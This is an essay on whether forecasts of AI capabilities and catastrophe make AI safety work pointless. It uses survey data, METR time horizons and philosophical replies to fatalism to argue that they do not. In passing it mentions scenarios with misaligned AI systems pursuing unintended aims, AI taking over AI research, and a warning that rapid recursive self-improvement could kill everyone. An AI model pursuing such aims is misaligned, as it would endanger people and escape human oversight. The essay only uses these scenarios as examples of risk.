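# Whether forecasts of AI capabilities and risks make safety work redundant

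## The question and the argument behind it

AI forecasts are predictions of what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and how much good or harm will follow. Research groups and governments publish them regularly. Some readers conclude from them that work on making AI safe is pointless, and opposite forecasts can lead to this same conclusion.

Two people could read the same survey and conclude, for opposite reasons, that AI safety work is pointless. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, about possible AI disasters. Even if AI advances rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10%. One reader concludes that since the catastrophe probably won't happen, safety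 work is unnecessary. The median expert also gives a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The other reader concludes that since experts already expect such an event, a few more researchers won't prevent it.

The two disagree about what will happen, but both conclude that there is no point in trying to change it. The question is whether that conclusion follows from a forecast of how AI will turn out.

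### Four kinds of forecast

The simplest kind of forecast is trend extrapolation, which takes a quantity that has grown at a steady rate and extends the line. In AI, people most often extrapolate the "time horizon", a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a skilled human, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for a task of any length. The length at which that chance falls to 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. A horizon of five hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, not that it can work alone for five hours.

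*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, though METR, which published it, cautions that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, it will be H₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay of early 2026, describes a forecast that started from a horizon of about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and a trend of slightly less than two doublings a year. Two full doublings would make twenty hours, so the trend pointed to somewhat less than that by the end of 2026. The author raised the median guess to 24 hours because the latest doublings might have been faster, but within a month decided that this was too low. By February the best horizon was 12 hours, according to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a study by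 the British Government Office for Science.

In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Separately, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that the real research tasks an AI can handle are far shorter than the extrapolations imply, and that their length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. Both findings could be right, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while METR itself says that most jobs are messier.

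Forecasters rely on expert judgement when they have no good series of data to extend, as CeSIA's textbook chapter *Forecasting* explains. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists had to forecast whether, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Such forecasts can go out of date quickly. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon (the same measure with a stricter success rate) to reach 3.4 hours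 by the end of 2026, but before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

A forecasting tournament collects predictions by a deadline and scores them once the outcomes are known. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, invited entries for the current round until 25 January and reported that its own staff had placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 round. In that round, scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, rose faster than the combined forecast, while public attention to AI rose more slowly. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI describes the contest as a way to track the worldview behind AI 2027, a scenario from 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities surge.

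Forecasting tournaments, unlike surveys about 2100, have a track record because their forecasts are scored, but only on questions that resolve soon. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that the questions people care about most, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, do not resolve until it is too late to use the answer.

The remaining kind is the scenario, a dated story of one possible future. The Government Office for Science wrote five for 2030 by combining six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how secure it is and how far countries cooperate. They range from "Slow Burn", where progress slows and security measures contain most harms, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, pose severe risks. The office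 calls the scenarios tools for testing policy and declines to estimate how likely each one is. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), takes the same approach with four scenarios, from a stall to an acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to discount any of them.

### Capability, risk and safety work

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI will be able to do and by when, and a risk forecast is an estimate of how likely some harm is. People often conflate the two, treating a date for AGI as if it were also a date for disaster or abundance.

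Forecasts of AI capabilities and risks are connected, as the Forecasting Research Institute's risk survey illustrates. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The median expert therefore considers the risk by 2100 about five times as large if progress is rapid, but still thinks such a catastrophe is unlikely. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a disaster was to become that large, and some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

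That last disagreement is about people. A correct forecast of AI capabilities can still leave the amount of harm uncertain, as two of the British scenarios show. AI progress slows in both, but security measures contain most harms in "Slow Burn", while many are hard to contain in "Open Frontier".

Safety work is research, engineering and policy meant to make harmful outcomes from AI less likely or less severe. It includes research into why models behave as they do, tests for dangerous abilities before release, filters against misuse, protection of models from theft, and laws or treaties that restrict developers. Forecasting on its own does not count, although safety workers use forecasts to decide what to work on. Work with this aim counts even if it achieves nothing, because otherwise the claim that safety work is worthless would be false by definition.

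Some forecasts are about safety work. The institute's experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

### The redundancy argument

Neither of the two readers spelled out the reasoning. Written out, it has three premises:

1. Forecasters state that outcome O will happen, or very probably will.
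2. If so, O will happen whatever safety workers do.
3. Effort that leaves the outcome unchanged is worthless.

Therefore, safety work is worthless.

This is the redundancy argument. If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Premise 1 is a claim about what forecasters have said, which anyone can look up. Premise 3 is a claim about value. Premise 2 connects the two, and both readers relied on it without noticing.

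The argument comes in three versions, depending on what one puts in for O.

In the first case, the outcome will be good even without safety work. The online *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists several reasons for expecting this. One is that any sufficiently intelligent system will recognise moral truths and act on them. Another is that many AI systems will coexist, each with an interest in preserving the law and property rights, and together they will stop any one of them from taking over. If either is correct, the AI systems themselves will prevent the disasters that safety researchers are trying to prevent.

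In the second version of the argument, safety work is redundant because the outcome will be bad anyway. A grim forecast alone doesn't establish this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to METR's estimate that research at Anthropic was already going about twice as fast, largely thanks to AI. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away, and that if it comes that fast it will probably kill everyone. But Mowshowitz also insisted that events need not go this way, because someone could stop the labs, the labs could stop themselves, or the estimates could be wrong. Someone who holds the bad-anyway version accepts the forecast but rules out these possibilities.

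The third version of the argument is that the technology will arrive anyway. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti presents and then rejects a case for this, which is that machines can in principle do the work of brains better, faster and more cheaply, and that over the long run whatever is smart, fast and cheap outcompetes what is not. The essay "The future of AI is already written" defends a view of this kind, known generally as technological determinism, in which technical and economic forces, rather than choices, determine which technologies people build. Unlike the other two versions, this one counts only against attempts to prevent or delay the technology, because a technology that is certain to arrive could still be safe or unsafe. To count against all safety work, it needs a further premise from one of the other versions, that the technology, once here, will turn out well or badly whatever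 anyone does.

### Two distinctions

The forecast in premise 1 could be unconditional or conditional. An unconditional forecast, written P(O), gives the probability of an outcome taking everything into account, including what people will do about it. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% in this sense has already allowed, accurately or not, for the safety work that others will do. A conditional forecast, written P(O | A) or P(O | not A), gives the probability of an outcome if someone takes, or does not take, a specific action A. "If governments do not intervene, superintelligence will arrive in 2030" is a conditional forecast.

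That last example comes from *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. Its gloomier predecessor was also conditional, at least in the news site Semafor's summary, which said that humanity does not survive if AI progress continues unchecked. The British scenarios leave out any intervention by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it might make.

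The expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe are conditional on a slow or rapid pace of AI progress, but not on any particular amount of safety work. They therefore do not give the probability of catastrophe with no safety work. Sempere notes that this probability would also be hard to test, because once people have taken measures against a risk, nobody can check a forecast that assumed they would take none.

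In these terms, premise 2 says that the probability of O is the same with safety work as without it.

The other distinction concerns the word "whatever" in that premise. Fatalism is the view that what will happen will happen whatever anyone does, while determinism is the view that every event, including every human choice, follows from earlier causes. Suppose an engineer searches for dangerous flaws in a model before its release, finds one and fixes it, and the release causes no harm. A determinist can say that the search had earlier causes and also helped cause the harmless release, which would have gone differently without it. A fatalist about the release says that it would have been harmless even if the engineer had never searched.

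It is easy to hold one view, determinism or fatalism, while arguing for the other. People who say that the future of AI is settled usually point to causes, such as competition between firms, rivalry between states, or a trend line that has held for years. These are reasons for determinism, whereas premise 2 is a fatalist claim.

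## Whether a true prediction makes action pointless

Suppose premise 1 holds in its strongest form, so the forecast is true and outcome O will happen. Premise 2 adds that O will happen whatever safety workers do. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether premise 2 follows from premise 1, mostly using examples about illnesses, battles and bombs. Few think it does, but they disagree about where the reasoning fails, and some of their answers concede more to the fatalist than others.

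### The idle argument

The oldest surviving full statement of the argument that fate makes action pointless is in Cicero's *de Fato* (*On Fate*), a dialogue from 44 BC. A sick person is wondering whether to call a doctor. If they are fated to recover, they will recover whether or not they call one, and if they are fated not to, they won't recover either way. So calling a doctor is pointless. The Christian theologian Origen later spelled out the remaining premise, that one of the two outcomes must be fated. The Greeks called this *argos logos*, the idle argument, because, as Cicero explains, anyone who followed it would do nothing for the rest of their life.

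The two readers of the AI survey each used half of the idle argument. One thought AI would turn out well whatever anyone did, like the patient who recovers anyway, and the other thought it would turn out badly, like the patient who dies anyway. The full argument combines both halves and reaches a much broader conclusion than either reader did. If it were sound, safety work would be pointless even for someone with no idea how AI will turn out, simply because it will turn out one way or another.

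Few AI forecasters believe in fate, but Cicero gives a second version of the argument that never mentions it. If it has been true from all eternity that you will recover, then you will recover whether or not you see a doctor, and if it has been false, you will not recover either way. This version assumes only that statements about the future are already true or false.

Aristotle had questioned that assumption about three centuries earlier, in a passage of *On Interpretation* about a sea battle. If it is true today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, it seems that the battle must happen, and Aristotle observed that nobody would then need to deliberate or take trouble over anything. On the usual reading, he avoided this conclusion by denying that the statement is true or false yet. The philosopher Michael Dummett argued in *Bringing About the Past* (1964) that this does little to answer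 the fatalist. Anyone who says that the statement will become true or false tomorrow admits that it is going to become one or the other, and the fatalist can restart the argument from there.

A better objection to the argument is to the phrase "cannot fail". A forecast of a battle cannot be true if no battle happens, but that follows from what "true" means and doesn't force the admirals to fight. If they had called the battle off, the forecast would have been false. Cicero reports that the logician Diodorus counted as possible only what is true or will be true, so that whatever is going to happen is unavoidable. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus disagreed, and held that a jewel can break even if it never does. In the same way, it could be true that people will never lose control of AI even though they could have lost it.

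### Events that are fated together

Chrysippus had a harder problem than Aristotle, because the Stoics believed that everything happens by fate. In the reply that Cicero records, Chrysippus accepts fate but denies that every fated event will happen whatever people do. He allows that a simple prediction, such as that Socrates will die on a certain day, comes true whatever Socrates does. But a prediction that Laius will father Oedipus is compound, because fate has settled both the birth and the sex that leads to it. Similarly, if Milo is fated to compete at Olympia, he must also be fated to have an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "co-fated" and included a patient's recovery among them. If you are fated to recover, you may also be fated to call the doctor who cures you. The Christian historian Eusebius preserves another of Chrysippus's examples, a coat that survives because its owner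 takes care of it.

A forecast that AI will cause no catastrophe by 2100 could be compound in this sense, because safety work may be one of the reasons it comes true. Someone who gives up safety work after reading the forecast would be like a patient who hears "you will recover" and cancels the doctor's appointment that would have helped them recover. In 1710 Leibniz, who called the argument "the lazy reason", also replied that the event will happen because people do what leads to it.

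Chrysippus accepted that some predictions are simple, meaning that they come true whatever anyone does. His example of Socrates' death makes fatalism harder to refute quickly, because there may be outcomes that no effort can change. We cannot settle by logic whether a given AI outcome is like the death of Socrates or the patient's recovery, because that depends on what causes it.

Cicero also reports an objection from Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy. Carneades argued that if everything happens through earlier causes, all those causes are linked in one chain and nothing is in our power. Since some things plainly are in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus, who lived before Carneades, had already replied to a similar argument from earlier philosophers. He said that a push starts a cylinder moving, but its shape makes it roll. In the same way, an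 impression from outside prompts a person to act, but the response depends on the person's character. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is enough for freedom.

Even if Carneades was right about freedom, that doesn't support the redundancy argument. The doctor still cures a patient who was never free to do anything except call. If earlier causes settled a safety researcher's whole career, one may question how much credit the researcher deserves, but that is a separate question from whether the research had any effect.

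Carneades also said that even Apollo could predict only events whose causes already lie in nature, because knowing an event in advance requires knowing what will cause it. If safety work is one of the causes of a safe outcome, someone who forecasts that outcome from its causes has to assume that the work will be done, so the forecast does not make the work unnecessary.

### The air-raid shelter

Dummett's version comes from London during the bombing of the Second World War, where, Dummett recalls, the idle argument was very popular. The siren sounds and you set off for the shelter. A fatalist stops you and reasons as follows:

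1. Either a bomb will kill you in this raid or it won't.
2. If it will, it will kill you whatever precautions you take, so your precautions will be ineffective.
3. If it won't, you will survive whatever precautions you neglect, so your precautions will be superfluous.

Some people have concluded that there is no point in taking precautions. They even applied this reasoning to particular bombs, saying that each one was either destined to kill you or not.

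Dummett assumes that nobody wants to accept the conclusion, and locates the mistake in the third step. That step moves from "you will survive" to "if you take no precautions, you will survive", and then to "your precautions are superfluous". Whether the first move is sound depends on what "if" means.

In elementary logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it can be true even if A and B have nothing to do with each other. With this weak "if", the first move is valid. If you will survive, then "if you take no precautions, you will survive" must be true. But if you go to the shelter, "if you take no precautions, a bomb will kill you" is also true, because its first half is false. The two sentences can therefore be true together, even though they look like opposites.

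This is enough to block the second move. Dummett says that precautions can be effective when you will survive if you take them (T → S) and a bomb will kill you if you don't (not-T → not-S), where T is "you take precautions" and S is "you survive". Both conditionals are required. The fatalist has shown only that not-T → S. When T and S are both true, all three conditionals are true, so the fatalist's conditional doesn't rule out that the precautions save you.

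The fatalist could insist on a stronger "if", as in "you would have survived even if you hadn't gone to the shelter". If that were true, the precautions would be superfluous. But the first move then fails, because "you will survive" doesn't imply that you would have survived without the shelter. The shelter may be what saves you. Dummett prefers to diagnose the argument with the weak "if" because the strong one is notoriously hard to define. No single meaning of "if" makes both moves sound, and the argument seems to work only because the meaning changes between them.

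Premise 2 of the redundancy argument has the same flaw if premise 1 is its only support. "O will happen" is about the actual course of events, in which people do a certain amount of safety work, while "O would happen without the safety work" is about a different course of events. In the example of the engineer who fixes a dangerous flaw before release, the first statement is true and the second is false.

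A pessimist who predicts catastrophe could appeal to the second step of the fatalist's argument, which Dummett calls indisputable: if a bomb is going to kill you, any precautions you take will be ineffective. This covers only the precautions that people actually take. If an AI catastrophe is going to happen, all the safety work anyone ever does will fail to prevent it, but it doesn't follow that more or better work would have failed. A Londoner who ignored the siren and died at home was also "going to be killed", and the shelter might still have saved them.

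### Why the choice looks obvious

The idle argument is persuasive partly because it resembles a good way of making decisions. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. You can choose an option that dominates the rest without knowing which state is real. The fatalist argues that staying at home dominates going to a shelter, because a bomb either will or won't kill you, and in both cases you would rather not have spent the night in the cold shelter.

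The engineer's search can be put in the same form. Assume that the search takes a month and finds the dangerous flaw if there is one, that the engineer can fix whatever it finds, and that nothing else could make the release harmful. There are then two ways to describe the possible states.

| | The release will cause harm | The release will cause no harm | The model has a dangerous flaw | The model has no dangerous flaw |
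|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search** | Harm, a month late | No harm, a month late | No harm, a month late | No harm, a month late |
| **Don't search** | Harm, on time | No harm, on time | Harm, on time | No harm, on time |

In both columns about harm, skipping the search is better because it saves a month. In the columns about flaws, skipping it is better only if the model has no flaw. The engineer's situation is the same in both halves of the table. The harm columns lead to the wrong answer because the search affects whether harm occurs, whereas whether the model has a flaw was already settled before the engineer decided anything.

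Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states do not depend on the act. The philosopher Isaac Levi notes in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that the statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory includes this requirement, since its states are probabilistically independent of acts. Philosophers dispute whether the independence must be probabilistic or causal, and whether one kind can hold without the other. The dispute does not affect the engineer's case, because the harm depends on the search both probabilistically and causally.

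"AI will turn out well" and "AI will turn out badly" are therefore poor states to use when deciding whether to work on safety, because the work is meant to influence which one occurs. Treating them as fixed assumes that the work has no effect, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

### What the fatalist still has

A fatalist can give up the idle argument and still have a case. The best material for it is a story, also in Dummett's article, about a tribe that sends its young men to hunt lions. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and take two days to return. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunt is already over. This seems absurd, so we challenge the chief to dance after observers have returned and reported that the young men were cowards. If he dances and they were still cowards, the dance doesn't work. If his limbs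 won't obey him, dancing was never in his power.

The chief can escape if the observers keep turning out to have lied whenever he dances. But then he can no longer find out whether the young men were brave without taking his own dancing into account. Dummett concludes that three beliefs do not fit together:

- The action makes the event more likely.
- The action is in my power.
- I can know whether the event happens independently of whether I intend to act.

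We usually assume we can know whether a past event happened independently of what we now intend to do, which is why trying to influence the past seems senseless. We don't assume this about many future events. For example, I can't know whether I will be in the shelter tonight independently of whether I intend to go.

This leaves room for a fatalist argument. If someone could know how AI will turn out, on evidence that is equally strong whatever people intend, then those people would have to admit that their efforts either make no difference or are not in their power. An astronomer's evidence for a coming eclipse, for example, is equally strong whether or not anyone tries to prevent it.

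Some of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey based their AI risk forecasts partly on the expectation that people would adopt new protective rules. The people deciding on those rules therefore can't treat the forecasts like the forecast of an eclipse, which will happen whatever they do. One researcher among thousands is in a slightly different position, because their plans hardly affect the evidence. But this shows at most that one person's effort has a small effect, and a small effect on a large risk may still be worth having.

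So the fatalist still has to show that O would happen without the effort. That takes evidence about causes, such as evidence that other people would do the same work anyway or that no available measure would change the outcome. Such evidence may exist for some outcomes, but the fact that a forecast is true doesn't provide it.

People who see all this can still feel that effort is useless once they believe that causes have settled the future. Richard Holton's essay "From Determinism to Resignation" discusses this reaction. People can come to feel this way by listing the causes of an outcome and leaving out their own effort. They include competition, chip supply and government policy because they observe them, but omit their own effort because they haven't decided on it yet. The list then looks complete and seems to lead to O by itself, although the missing effort may be one of O's causes.

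### Predicting one's own choices

If people should put their own effort on the list, they need a way to estimate it. Dummett distinguishes between predicting the future from causal laws and knowing it through one's own intention, as when I know that I will be at home tonight because I have decided to stay in. Someone who is still deciding what to do seems able to use only the first method, and some philosophers deny that they can use even that.

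Their view is called "deliberation crowds out prediction". They hold that while you are deciding between red and white wine, you should not assign any probability to your ordering the red, though somebody at the next table may think it 70% likely. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that such probabilities serve no purpose. You compare the options by what you expect to result from each and how much you would like it, then take the one you like best. How likely you were to take it plays no part in the comparison.

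Levi also argues from bets. Suppose you prefer red, you control the order, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $10 if you order red. If you buy the ticket for $6 and order the red you wanted anyway, you gain $4. You would gain at any price below $10. So if the price you are willing to pay measures your probability, your probability of ordering red is 100%. But if you are certain that you will order red, white is no longer a real possibility for you, so you have nothing to choose between and no use for a rule for choosing well. Levi concludes that deliberating agents should not use probabilities of their own options to work out what the options are worth.

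Levi says an agent can have such probabilities, but that they are a "useless epiphenomenon" as far as deliberation is concerned. This is milder than the conclusion people often attribute to Levi, who does not claim that assigning them is self-contradictory.

In his 2002 article *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz objected to the betting argument. He pointed out that you might be willing to buy the ticket and order red together, yet be wary of buying the ticket on its own because you doubt that you will order red. Levi answers that someone who considers the bet on its own, as if they had no control over what they order, has stopped deliberating and may then assign whatever probabilities they like.

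Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) is the most thorough attack on the whole thesis. Hájek denies that betting prices always measure probabilities. You are probably very confident that you will fall asleep tonight. If someone promised you a million dollars for doing so, you might lie awake, and your confidence would fall. The bet affects whether you fall asleep, just as a bet on your own choice affects what you choose.

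Hájek also thinks that people have plenty of evidence about what they will choose. They know what they chose in similar situations and can notice a slight leaning towards red that nobody else can detect. It would be odd if onlookers could assign a probability while the person with the best evidence could not. Banning probabilities for one's own choices would also rule out probabilities for events that depend on those choices. If I am choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and I believe my wife will worry if and only if I go to Iraq, I could not have a probability for her worrying either.

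Levi's argument treats an option as unavailable once the agent is certain of not taking it. Hájek replies that being certain of what you will do doesn't remove your ability to do something else. You can be certain that you will order red wine and still be able to order white. Of his replies, this one is the most useful for assessing the redundancy argument.

Others have tried to defend parts of the thesis. Liu and Price treat it as a special case of a more general feature of first-person thought, called transparency. If you ask me whether I believe that it will rain, I think about the weather rather than examining my mind. If you ask me what I am going to do, I think about what to do. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the more modest claim that a free agent's choice cannot always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and the situation and even if the agent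 uses no random procedure. This claim still allows for many successful predictions.

I think Hájek is right that people can assign probabilities to their own actions while deliberating. But neither side supports the thought "I will probably do this, so I may as well", because Spohn and Levi hold that the probability is useless in deciding, and Hájek, who defends having it, insists that the agent can still do otherwise.

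### When the record is bad

Wine is an easy case, because whoever decides to order red will succeed in ordering it. In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, Katia Vavova argues that the real difficulty arises with things that are hard to do. She borrows an example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which I am thinking of running a marathon. This takes months of training, and I have kept only about 30% of my past exercise resolutions, so I will probably give up. If I believe that, it is hard to see how I can sincerely resolve to run, but if I don't, I seem to be irrational.

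Vavova then compares this with a second case, also from Marušić, in which I am sure to train but can run only if I win a place in a lottery, with a 30% chance of winning. A bookmaker taking bets on whether I will run should offer the same odds in both cases. But I should view them differently, because I can decide to keep training and can't decide to win the lottery. If I treat giving up like losing the lottery, I make a factual mistake, since the training is up to me. I also make a practical mistake, which may cause me to fail.

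In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Marušić goes further than Vavova. Marušić argues that if something is up to us, we can decide what to do instead of predicting it, and the reasons that make a decision rational differ from those that make a prediction rational. So a person who cares enough about keeping a resolution can be rational in expecting to keep it, even when the evidence suggests otherwise. Marušić rejects several easier answers, including that people who make promises despite such evidence are only promising to try.

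This is hard to accept in full. Someone who has broken seven of ten resolutions and sincerely believes they will keep the next one will often be wrong, and other people may be relying on them. Vavova more cautiously holds that a bad record still shows that the thing is difficult, and that ignoring this is also a mistake. A longtime smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can avoid trying during a stressful month and can find people to help. The statistics are useful for planning how to quit, but they are not a reason to carry on smoking. Vavova admits that it is unclear how to express this as probabilities. Perhaps people should be less confident that they will fail than the statistics suggest, or perhaps the statistics are weaker evidence when the outcome is up to them.

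### A company that forecasts itself

Suppose the board of an AI company has to decide whether to train a model that could help people make biological weapons. The company's forecasters report a 90% chance that the company will train such a model within two years. A board member says that since the company is going to train the model anyway, there is no point in discussing whether it should.

The forecasters may have done nothing wrong. Hájek says that groups can have probabilities and can deliberate, and that the ban on predicting one's own choices is especially implausible for them. A company can have one team predict what the board will do while the board decides. The team's 90% estimate is then like the bookmaker's odds on the marathon, and outside investors or regulators could reasonably use it.

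The board member makes the mistake that Vavova describes. The board decides whether to train the model, and "we will probably approve this" is not a reason to approve it. The remark is mostly a prediction of the board's own vote, though it sounds like information about the world.

A forecast about a company's own future usually combines predictions about things it can't control with predictions about its own decisions. The board can't decide whether the training method will work or whether enough chips will be available, just as a runner can't decide the result of the marathon lottery. It does decide whether to start the training run, how long to test the model and whether to release it. If the 90% combines a 95% chance that the method would work if the company tried it with a nearly equal chance that the board will say yes, only the 95% is about something the board can't change. A prediction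 that a rival would build the model anyway is different from both, because it is about somebody else's choice.

The board can still learn from a prediction of its own vote. Suppose that the company has promised ten times to delay a launch if testing turned up problems, and has kept the promise three times. A board that now sincerely promises to delay the next launch shouldn't treat this record as proof that it will break its word, but it shouldn't ignore the record either. The low forecast is a reason to bind itself more tightly. Like the smoker, it can arrange for help, for example by giving an outside evaluator the power to block the release, or by deciding, before anyone has announced a date, which test results will stop a launch.

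An employee's position is different. An engineer at the company does not control the board's vote and may have to treat it much as the bookmaker does. If the engineer thinks the board is 90% likely to approve the model, it makes sense to plan for that, perhaps by working on safeguards that would be needed once the model exists. But the engineer can also argue against approval, refuse to work on the project or warn the board about a flaw. The engineer controls those acts, and they could affect the vote, so a forecast of the vote that ignores them is incomplete.

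## What a probability says about the value of effort

So far this report has assumed that the forecast is true. Real AI forecasts are mostly probabilities, and people also use these to argue that safety work is pointless. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an average estimate of 10.2% from 241 language models. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. These forecasts are unconditional, so if the risk is 10%, the other 90% includes futures in which AI does no such harm because people worked to prevent it. The 90% is therefore not the chance that safety work is unnecessary.

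### The same forecast, different effects

An unconditional forecast is an average over everything that people might do. If e stands for a level of effort, then

P(O) = Σ P(e) × P(O | e)

where P(e) is the chance that people will make that much effort, P(O | e) is the chance of the outcome if they do, and Σ means adding up the results for every level.

Suppose O is an AI catastrophe, and people are equally likely to make a little effort or a lot to prevent it. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, disagree about how much the amount of effort affects the probability of O.

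| | Risk with little effort | Risk with much effort | Published forecast | What the extra effort achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| **Ben** | 19% | 1% | 10% | 18 points |

Ben's forecast is the average of 19% and 1%, so he and Ana both publish 10%. If Ana is right, safety work doesn't reduce the risk. If Ben is right, it cuts the risk from 19% to 1%, assuming for now that the effort causes the difference. A forecasting tournament would give them the same score whatever happened, so even an excellent record on such questions wouldn't show which of them to believe about safety work.

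People can also agree about the value of effort and publish very different forecasts. Suppose two more forecasters accept Ben's 19% and 1%. One is 90% sure that people will make a lot of effort and publishes 2.8%. The other is 90% sure that they will make only a little and publishes 17.2%. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that some of the disagreement about AI risk arises this way, because some forecasters assume, without saying so, strict regulation and heavy spending on safety, while others don't. The middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, but nobody can tell from those answers how much of the spread comes from different assumptions about effort.

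P(doom) is a common nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* separates that probability into two parts: how likely people are to survive if they do nothing about the risk, and how far sustained effort could reduce it. Only the second part is about the value of effort, though the first limits how much risk there is to remove.

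### How much a forecast rules out

A forecast does put some limit on what effort can achieve. The chance that the disaster does not happen is also an average over levels of effort:

1 − P(O) = Σ P(e) × P(not O | e)

None of the terms in the sum is negative, so no single term can be larger than the total. For any one level of effort, P(e) × P(not O | e) is therefore at most 1 − P(O). Dividing by P(e) gives

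P(not O | e) ≤ (1 − P(O)) / P(e)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 95% and the chance of a huge international safety programme at 5%. The programme's chance of success could then be as high as 0.05 / 0.05, or 100%, so the forecaster could consistently believe that disaster is certain without the programme and impossible with it. If the forecaster instead thought the programme 50% likely, its chance of success could be at most 10%.

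A grim forecast is therefore strong evidence against the value of efforts that the forecaster expected people to make, but may be no evidence against efforts that the forecaster thought unlikely. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so the international programme could still be useless, and one researcher can't start it alone.

The same steps give a ceiling on the risk given e, P(O | e) ≤ P(O) / P(e), which matters to readers reassured by a low forecast. A forecaster who puts both the risk and the chance that people will neglect safety at 10% could still believe that neglect makes disaster certain. If enough people gave up safety work because of the low forecast, they would cause the neglect that the forecaster had thought unlikely.

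If the forecast probability of disaster is exactly 1, every level of effort that the forecaster considers possible has zero chance of success. If it is exactly 0, none of them ends in disaster. Premise 2 of the redundancy argument follows only from these two values, and even they don't cover a level of effort that the forecaster gives no chance at all. For such a level, P(e) is zero, and because we can't divide by zero, the forecast puts no limit on what that effort would achieve. For example, someone who is certain that governments will never pause AI development could be certain of disaster and still think that a pause would prevent it. Hájek's point about wine applies to governments too, since being certain that they won't do something doesn't make them unable to do it.

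At least one in twenty of the AI researchers answered 0%, or a number that rounds to it. But if a researcher's unrounded estimate was 0.4%, and they thought there was a 1% chance that everyone would neglect safety, they could have put the risk as high as 40% if everyone did.

### Whether effort does most at even odds

People who have no estimate of the risk at each level of effort often fall back on a general model. Owen Cotton-Barratt sets out its basic idea in an essay on problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose a problem has a threshold D, so that spending D solves it and spending less achieves nothing. If you knew D, a graph of success against spending would be a single step. Uncertainty about D smooths the step into a curve that starts flat, becomes steep and flattens out again.

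The usual formula for an S-shaped curve like this is the logistic one. If p is the chance of success and x is the amount of effort, then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

where m is the effort that gives even odds of success and k controls how steep the curve is. The gain from a little more effort is the slope of the curve, which works out as k × p(1 − p). That is 0.25k when p is 50%, 0.09k when p is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01k when p is 1% or 99%. A little extra effort therefore achieves about 25 times as much at even odds as it does when success is nearly certain or nearly hopeless.

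In this model, each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. For example, work that doubles the odds of success reduces a 50% risk of disaster to 33%, a 20% risk to 11% and a 99% risk to 98%. A pessimist and an optimist could therefore agree on how much a piece of research improves the odds, but disagree about whether it saves many lives.

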